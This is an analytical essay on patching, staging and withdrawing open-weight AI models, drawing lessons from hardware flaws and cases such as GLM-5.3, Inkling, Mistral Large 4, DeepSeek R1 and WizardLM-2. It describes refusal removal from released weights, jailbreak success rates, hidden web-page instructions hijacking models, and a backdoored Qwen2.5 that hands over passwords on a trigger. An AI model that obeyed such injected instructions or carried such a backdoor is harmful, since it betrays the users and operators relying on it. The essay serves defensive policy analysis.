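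Another difference is that devices wear out and weights don't. If a fifth of the vulnerable phones still in use disappeared each year, only about a third would remain after five years and a tenth after ten, without Apple doing anything. As long as one copy of a model's weights survives, people can make more, even after the developer has published a replacement.

In most of the hardware cases, the owner of a vulnerable device is also the likely victim, so a journalist with an old iPhone has good reason to replace it. The Switch is closer to an open-weight model because some owners wanted to use the flaw themselves, to run software that Nintendo had not approved. Those owners had good reason to keep their old consoles when new ones no longer had the flaw, just as someone who wants to misuse a model would keep the version that helps them most.

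The need for physical access also limits how far an attack on hardware can spread. If breaking into a phone takes ten minutes, breaking into 10,000 phones takes about 1,700 hours, and the attacker first has to get hold of them. But once one person has removed a model's refusals and shared the result, 10,000 others can download it. The Intel flaw comes closest to the model case, because a key extracted from one machine might have worked against a whole generation of machines, though an attacker would still have needed to reach each target's data.

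Boot ROMs and published weights differ most in who can change them. Neither the maker nor an attacker can alter a boot ROM, which is why restarting an iPhone removed what checkm8 had done. A developer can't alter the copies of its weights that other people hold, but those people can, and no restart will undo their changes. The word "unpatchable" therefore understates the problem with weights. Apple could predict what boot code its old phones would contain in 2026, but OpenAI can't know what people will have turned gpt-oss into by then.

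### Advice that carries over

Apple's Secure Enclave protected data even after an attacker had taken over the phone's main processor, because it was a separate component that the attacker did not yet control. Someone who runs their own copy of a model controls everything on their computer, including any filter. Later layers of defense therefore have to be outside that computer, such as the checks a bank makes before transferring money or a DNA supplier makes before filling an order.

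Companies that build on someone else's model can also use Cisco's approach to the Tegra flaw. Cisco couldn't repair Nvidia's code, but it could block access to the flaw in its own products. Similarly, if people discover that web pages can carry hidden instructions to a model, a bank can disconnect its chatbot from the web without waiting for the model's developer.

After repairing a model, developers need to repeat the whole search for flaws, including attacks that the previous model withstood. The history of the A12 and the Tegra X2 shows the risk of testing only against the attack that broke the last model. A new model may also accept new kinds of input from strangers, such as images, and these deserve particular attention, as USB recovery modes do in chips.

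The most transferable lesson is to put as little as possible into the part that cannot change. Attackers can't exploit a recovery mode that was left out of the boot ROM. The same reasoning supports filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. A developer could go further and publish a general model while keeping a version with extra training in virology or hacking on its own servers, so that it could still correct or withdraw that version. This would disadvantage people with good reasons to run the specialised version privately, such as a hospital laboratory that can't send its data elsewhere.

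This advice is harder to follow for a model than for a chip. The designers of a boot ROM know which functions it needs and can leave out the rest, but people want a general model because it can do many things that its developer didn't plan. Leaving something out of a model is also less permanent, because an attacker can pay to restore knowledge that the developer filtered out, whereas a phone's owner can't add a recovery mode to its boot ROM.

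## Releasing in stages to find flaws before the weights go out

In a staged release, the developer of an AI model widens access step by step and publishes the weights last, so that people find some of the flaws while the developer can still repair them or cancel the release. The developer can let customers use the model on the company's own servers for weeks and still change the weights, whereas Apple has to settle what an iPhone's boot ROM contains before any customer can use the phone.

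### What each stage can reveal

In July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed releasing models in stages. Defenders would use a model through an API to find weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers would get white-box access. The public would get a monitored service before the company published any weights. The company said a model need not reach the last stage. But it had not yet decided what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage or holding it back, and promised to publish stop conditions later.

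The table suggests some conditions. It also includes use by the developer's own staff and the release of a smaller model.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Result that should stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the developer's staff | Unwanted behaviour during long, ordinary tasks | The model keeps exceeding its instructions after retraining |
| Vetted partners | How much specialists can do with the model once its refusals are gone | An altered copy exceeds the limit set beforehand |
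| Hosted service | Jailbreaks and failures that only a large number of users would find | Users are still reporting new serious flaws |
| Weights of a smaller model | How quickly people remove its safeguards, and what they do with it | Altered copies are more dangerous than the tests predicted |
| Weights of the full model | Attacks and uses that nobody tried earlier | None, because the developer can't undo this stage |

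Thinking Machines expects a monitored public service to show how people might misuse a model once the controls are gone, and it probably will for careless users. But someone planning a serious attack has good reason to avoid a service that logs requests, especially if the company has announced that the weights will be available in two weeks. The absence of serious misuse during the hosted stage is therefore weak evidence that there will be none after the weights are released.

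Most customers of a hosted service can't alter the model, so the developer will learn a lot about jailbreaks from a hosted stage but almost nothing about the attacks that become possible once the weights are published. To learn about those attacks before release, the developer needs testers to fine-tune and edit a copy of the model during the hosted stage.

Releasing a smaller model's weights first does expose that model to those attacks, but the developer can't take those weights back either. The results may also understate the larger model's risk, because the dangerous capabilities that safeguards hold back tend to grow with model size.

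### GPT-2, gpt-oss and Inkling

OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. The company released smaller versions first and the full model later that year.

In mid-2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, saying it needed to run more safety tests and couldn't recall the weights once they were released. Outside reviewers' advice improved the tests before the release in August, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI changed the model in response to the results. The extra weeks would also have helped the company finish its product, so the delay alone doesn't show how much it gave up for safety.

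Mira Murati, who was at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2, now runs Thinking Machines, which released Inkling with its full weights on 15 July 2026. The company had staged the release privately by first giving four organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested hacking and weapons knowledge, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. They found no abilities that would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open models. The company reports no changes to Inkling as a result of the tests.

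Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small, which it was still testing, and promised to publish them "once that work is complete" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). It released them about two weeks later. Inkling-Small has less than a third as many weights as Inkling, so more people can afford to run and retrain it, which warranted separate tests. The company did not describe any repairs.

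Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in staging. Axios describes its strategy as a bet that businesses want models they can customise. The company recommends hosted fine-tuning as a stage before open weights, and it sells that service through its Tinker platform, which lets customers fine-tune models on the company's servers. The advice is still good, because a provider can learn from such a service whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals while there is still time to retrain the original.

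### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (Baptista and Chen). Wagner was not a disinterested observer, because Concordia AI co-wrote the risk framework with Z.ai.

Accounts differ on who first got access to GLM-5.3. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes vetted security partners evaluating the model in controlled settings before access was broadened. But SiliconANGLE reported at launch that the model was already available to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service, which started at $18 a month. Both accounts could be right if the partners began testing before the announcement. Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users,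 so subscribers may have had a more restricted version.

Dataconomy reported that Z.ai also gave subscribers GLM-5.2 first, on 13 June, and published its weights three days later. If GLM-5.3 would otherwise have followed the same schedule, the safety work accounts for about 11 of the 14 days. The delay also had commercial value, because customers who wanted the new model had to get it from Z.ai or its partners. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to publish immediately is also an effective way to advertise its abilities.

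By the time of the announcement, Z.ai had added filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. On the page for the published model, *GLM-5.3*, the company doesn't say what it changed during the two weeks. It reports the same scores on three hacking tests as at launch, including 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can exploit them. Z.ai may have strengthened the refusals without repeating these tests, but there is no sign that it reduced the model's ability.

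Z.ai might have been able to reduce GLM-5.3's hacking ability before releasing the weights. According to Axios, the model was built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training, in which Z.ai had it practise hacking tasks. The company could have repeated that training without those tasks, and an attacker would then have had to train the model on them himself. But the model might have lost some of the programming skill Z.ai was selling, and two weeks would have left little time to find out.

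*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that once the weights were public, Anthropic, a competitor, found that it could remove most of the model's refusals while leaving its general scientific ability largely intact. Other developers published altered copies within days. CAISI's assessment, which called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking so far, appeared on 17 September, about three weeks after the planned release date.

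Z.ai also staged the release of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. People first used it under the name Ox Alpha on platforms such as OpenRouter, without knowing who had made it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then revealed that the model was its own and published the weights, apparently while those of the larger model were still due. Anthropic later used Flash to turn publicly known software flaws into a working exploit for an estimated $20. A developer that treats the smaller model as a harmless trial run may publish a dangerous model while still testing the larger one.

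### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, 23 days after the preview began, news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted the safeguards accordingly. It is unclear whether those changes came from what preview users found or were made before the preview.

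Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, more than any other open model it compared, but this figure covers only the model as shipped. Mistral also gives selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised variant. This may keep some dangerous skills out of the public weights, depending on how much the two versions differ.

The preview let Mistral sell access before customers could run the model themselves. The model's licence also limits competition after publication, because other companies need a commercial agreement to offer Large 4 as a service. Mistral therefore had less to lose from publishing than a developer whose rivals can host its model freely.

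Before their hosted stages had produced results, Mistral and Z.ai both announced roughly when they would publish the weights. If testing had then revealed a serious flaw, they would have had to break a public promise. It would be better to announce how long the first round of testing will last and set a release date only after seeing the results.

### How long a second chance takes

There is no public evidence that a stage led a developer to change the weights or stop the release in any of the cases since 2025. The stages may still have helped, because developers may fix flaws without reporting them, and the public may never learn of models they withhold. But the public stages were too short for developers to fix much.

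Suppose a developer freezes a candidate model, offers it through a hosted service and gives it to outside testers, all on the same day. The testers take 22 days, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and find that an altered copy of the model gives too much help with hacking. The developer needs five days to confirm the finding and trace its cause, then retrains the model and has the testers repeat the whole assessment.

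| Step | Repeat the later training | Train again from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 22 days | 22 days |
| Confirm the finding and its cause | 5 days | 5 days |
| Retrain | 14 days | 56 days |
| Repeat the test | 22 days | 22 days |
| Review the results and decide | 3 days | 3 days |
| **Total** | **66 days** | **108 days** |

The 56 days are Ai2's estimate for training Olmo 3, and the other durations, except CAISI's, are assumptions. Training a much larger model from scratch could take longer. On the shorter schedule, a first test of GLM-5.3 that began on 14 August would have led to publication around 19 October instead of the end of August. Testers working at CAISI's pace would not have finished the first test in the two weeks Z.ai allowed. Mistral's 23 days would have left one day for repairs after the test.

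If the repaired model also fails, another round of confirmation, retraining and testing adds 41 days. The shorter schedule then takes 107 days, or about 15 weeks.

A developer can save time by testing earlier versions of the model during training. If testers can do half of the first assessment that way, the schedule falls from 66 days to 55. Repeating only the tests related to the repair would save more time, but the developer could miss damage elsewhere, such as new refusals of harmless requests. It is safer to run a few tests in every area and more in the area that failed.

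The hosted service can stay open during this time. The developer can add a filter against the flaw, keep earning money and use customers' failed or suspicious requests in the next round of tests. Delaying only the weights therefore costs less than withholding the whole model for two months, although customers who need the weights still have to wait.

### The case for releasing sooner

Defenders also need capable models. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced tools, and that a few closed providers should not control those tools. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its servers supports this argument. Thinking Machines adds that the stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

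Holding each new open model for 66 days would add about two months to the four-to-seven-month gap AISI found between open and closed models on hacking tasks. Defenders who depend on open models would have older tools, but the hold would not delay attackers who had found a way to misuse a closed model.

But defenders can do much of their work without the weights. Kumari reports that defenders using the hosted Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted organisations, identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects with a GLM model, which it can run on its own machines. The weights matter most to people who can't send their data to an outside company or who fear that a provider will block them in an emergency. A developer could send these people the weights early under contract, but the weights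 might leak, as Mistral's did from a customer in 2024.

Publishing the weights too soon can also undo some of the defenders' work. Z.ai said at launch that its models had helped find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Only 53 of them, about 2%, were public. Z.ai was keeping most of the others secret while it notified the projects. Some projects may already have fixed their flaws, but two weeks gave the rest very little time. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August could look for the same flaws. A developer should track how many of the serious flaws remain unfixed and consider that number when deciding whether to publish.

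If a rival releases a comparable model during a staged release, the developer can reasonably shorten its tests for dangers that the rival's model already poses, but it should still fix flaws specific to its own model. For example, if preview users have found that hidden instructions in web pages can take control of the model, the developer should finish fixing that before releasing the weights.

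## New versions and withdrawals after release

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still release a corrected model or a separate filter, warn users, or take the files down. Each of these steps works only if other people cooperate.

| Step | Whom it reaches | Whom it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a corrected version | Users who hear of it and switch | Anyone who keeps the old copy |
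| Release a filter | Companies and hosts that install it | Anyone who runs the model without it |
| Warn users | People who can change how they use the model | People who want to exploit the flaw, and who may learn of it from the warning |
| Take down the files | People who would not look for another copy | People who already have one or will search for one |

A companion filter is a separate program or model that checks requests, answers or both. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with one called the Safety Checker, which compares each finished image with a fixed list of forbidden concepts, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. The developers hid the list to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, but that doesn't hinder someone who runs the model without the filter.

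Filters are more useful to companies with customers to protect, partly because they are quick to change. A bank, for example, can replace its filter without changing the model behind its chatbot. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in their October 2026 guidance that retrained weights may lag behind new threats, and advised companies to keep filters, usage limits and human oversight that they can update quickly.

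### Whether the new version is safer

A point release is a revised version of a model that the developer publishes alongside the old one. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and a point release, R1-0528, in late May. DeepSeek called it a minor upgrade and published the weights without a detailed description, according to Outlook Business' *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Releases Updated R1 Model on Hugging Face*. A company running R1 therefore could not easily tell which flaws, if any, the update fixed.

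CAISI later compared R1, R1-0528 and a newer model, V3.1. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Cisco had earlier reported a 100% success rate against the original R1, but the two tests differed, so the six-point gap doesn't measure how much the update helped.

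The update also seems to have made censorship worse. CAISI later evaluated R1-0528 and called it the most censored of the Chinese models it had tested, which included the original R1.

DeepSeek's later releases did no better at fixing known flaws. V3.1 was no more secure than R1-0528. FAR.AI found that V4-Pro, released in 2026, refused every harmful request that testers made directly. But *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier V3.2 worked on V4-Pro every time, unchanged. DeepSeek could have tried that jailbreak before it finalized the new weights.

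Studies of other model families disagree about whether newer models are safer. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that safety did not improve consistently over time, and that Alibaba's Qwen3 models could be less safe than the older Qwen2.5. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks, found that recent models were much more resistant than earlier ones. Size may explain part of that improvement, because *PandaGuard* found that larger models of the same generation tended to be safer. Three of the older models in *SoK* have only 7 or 8 billion weights, while the newer ones include a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. Even against the newer models in *SoK*, the most advanced attacks succeeded more than half the time.

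A new version can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 open and closed models on safety, security and privacy. In most of the model families where it compared two generations, the newer one did worse on privacy despite gains elsewhere. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor but 21.7 points lower on privacy.

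They also found that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can make a model less robust. On the same base architecture, distillation cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6 when the new model did not go on to learn from its own attempts. A developer that uses distillation to make a cheaper version of a model should therefore test it as a new model.

Updates to hosted models can also make them worse. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) found that successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models did not steadily become harder to jailbreak. But OpenAI can move all its users back to an earlier version, as it did with GPT-4o.

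These results give a bank good reason to check, before installing a point release, that the update fixes the flaw and doesn't leak more customer data than the old version. If those checks take two months, its chatbot remains exposed during that time unless a filter covers the flaw. Developers could shorten the wait by listing what they fixed and publishing the same tests for both versions.

### How long old versions stay in use

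Developers often give each version of a model its own repository, a page on Hugging Face that holds the model's files. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that this breaks the continuity between versions. A program that fetches Llama 3.1 by name will keep fetching it after Meta publishes newer versions. Replacing the files in the old repository would reach more programs, but it could break products whose owners had not agreed to a change.

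Download figures suggest that old models remain popular. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), total downloads of Meta's Llama models rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, although Meta released few models in the year to March. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, counted more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 alone, both released in 2024. That is more than Lambert and Brand's total for all Llama models over a longer period. The two teams must have counted differently, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

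Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Automated software may download the same model thousands of times, while a large company may download it once and run it on thousands of machines. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service through which people use models that other companies host. Llama's share of open-model use there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although the data covers only the ten most used open models each month. People who use hosted models apparently switch much faster than the download counts suggest.

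*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) also found rapid change. About half of the 1,000 most popular models were replaced from one snapshot to the next. But a model that drops off that list can still be running in hospitals and banks.

Some users have no new version to switch to. Along with R1, DeepSeek published smaller models distilled from it. An undated Hugging Face page, apparently from 2025, showed about 7.5 million downloads for five of these, compared with about 1 million for R1-0528 and the one small model distilled from it. A company whose computers could run only the smallest old model, with 1.5 billion weights, could not switch to the new small model, which had 8 billion.

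Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives a rough idea of how quickly people abandon an old model. Its publisher, Runway, removed it in August 2024, but a volunteer group keeps a copy online. In April 2025 Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads of that copy, apparently for the previous month. By November the figure had fallen to 2.36 million, a decline of about 6.5% a month.

Suppose that 10,000 companies run a flawed chat model when its developer publishes a correction. One fifth of them never update, and 6.5% of the remaining old users switch each month. The share still exposed after a year is

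0.20 + 0.80 × 0.935^12 ≈ 0.56,

or about 5,600 companies. If a clear warning persuaded 20% of the remaining old users to switch each month, the share would fall to about 25%. It could never fall below 20%, however long the developer waited.

The 56% is only an illustration, because the decline in downloads of one image generator is weak evidence about how fast companies update chat models. It also covers only companies that could be harmed by their own chatbots, and leaves out people who want to misuse the flaw, who will not update.

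### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of three language models, then deleted it within hours. The team said the next day that it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, Android Authority reported. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before release, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

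404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by the time Microsoft withdrew the model, several people had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. The hosting company OctoAI described a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed that it must be toxic.

OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 and had another company, Vijil, test it for toxicity. The model scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the model Microsoft had built it from. OctoAI reported a score of 92.93 for an older chat model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but the individual results in its table average 98.49. By that average, WizardLM-2 did about as well as a model that many people were already using.

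OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good score. A test for insults and threats also does not measure whether a model will help with weapons. Still, the missed test probably did little harm in this case. If the test had revealed a serious danger, Microsoft would have learned of it too late to keep the weights private.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for almost two years when Runway removed it. The removal mainly inconvenienced people with ordinary uses for the model. According to dn6, a Hugging Face user, some software had looked up its settings in Runway's repository and no longer worked unless the user had a saved copy. Pointing the software at another copy fixed the problem. At least one more archive of the model was online in 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*.

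DeepInfra stopped offering *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* because few customers used it, and redirected requests for it to a newer image generator. A host could replace a dangerous model in the same way, and its customers would not have to change anything.

Withdrawing a model can create a new risk for people who still need it, because they have to trust a stranger's copy, which could contain a hidden backdoor. Help Net Security reported that researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public data set and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a Qwen2.5 model, which then handed over a project's passwords when its input contained a trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a file's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file matches the original. A developer that withdraws a model should therefore leave its page online, with the reason for the withdrawal, a link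 to a replacement and the means to check old copies.

There is no known case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer withdrawing a major chat model over safety. Taking files down makes most sense in the first few hours, when few people have copies and nobody has built products on the model. After two years, a warning and a good replacement will usually help honest users more than removing the files.

### Do more examiners mean more repairs?

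Supporters of open weights answer that a developer doesn't have to make every repair itself. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Microsoft's industry letter of July 2026, companies argued that open models let flaws be "discovered and remediated across many teams". They wrote that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They compared open models to open-source software, which outsiders have examined and improved for decades.

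The published letter now lists more than 200 signatories. Many have a commercial interest in open weights, including Meta and Mistral, which publish models, and companies that host them. But good evidence supports their argument. Outsiders found the refusal direction in open chat models and the forged-reasoning attack on gpt-oss, and in both cases they could study the models' activations. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them.

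Outsiders also repair open-weight models after release, which they could not do with GPT-5 because OpenAI has not published its weights. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) released retrained versions of two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models that were meant to resist jailbreaks better.

The comparison with software is weaker for distributing repairs. If two programmers each fix a bug in an open-source program, its maintainers can usually put both fixes in the next version. If two teams each retrain the same model, they produce two separate models. Someone could merge them, but Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging can weaken a model's built-in protections. Users also have to find the repaired model among more than 2 million on Hugging Face, about half of which have had fewer than 200 downloads (Hugging Face, 2026).

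Suppose a hosted model and an open model each have 100 flaws. The provider finds and repairs 50 in the hosted model, while outsiders find and repair 90 in the open one. A bank that installs every repair has only 10 flaws left, so it is better off with the open model. A fraudster with an old copy of the open model can still use all 100 and read about the 90 that outsiders found. The companies' argument is therefore strong for the bank but doesn't apply to the fraudster. The companies concede part of this when they write in the letter that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

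Publicizing a flaw also has different effects when the flaw can't be patched. A software company usually asks researchers to keep a flaw secret until it has a repair ready. FAR.AI tells developers about flaws that they can patch, but shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. This is reasonable when companies can protect themselves with a filter, because they need to know what to block. But Microsoft and NVIDIA point out that attackers may act on the same information, so hosts and large users should hear first, and the published account should leave out the working attack.

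A developer fixing a serious flaw should first contact the companies that host its model, because each can switch thousands of customers to the new version at once. It should then put a warning on the old model's page. Half of all downloads on Hugging Face go to only 200 models, so warnings on a few pages could reach many people, though not the automated programs that download files without reading the page. Banks and hospitals that run their own copies have to replace them on their own.
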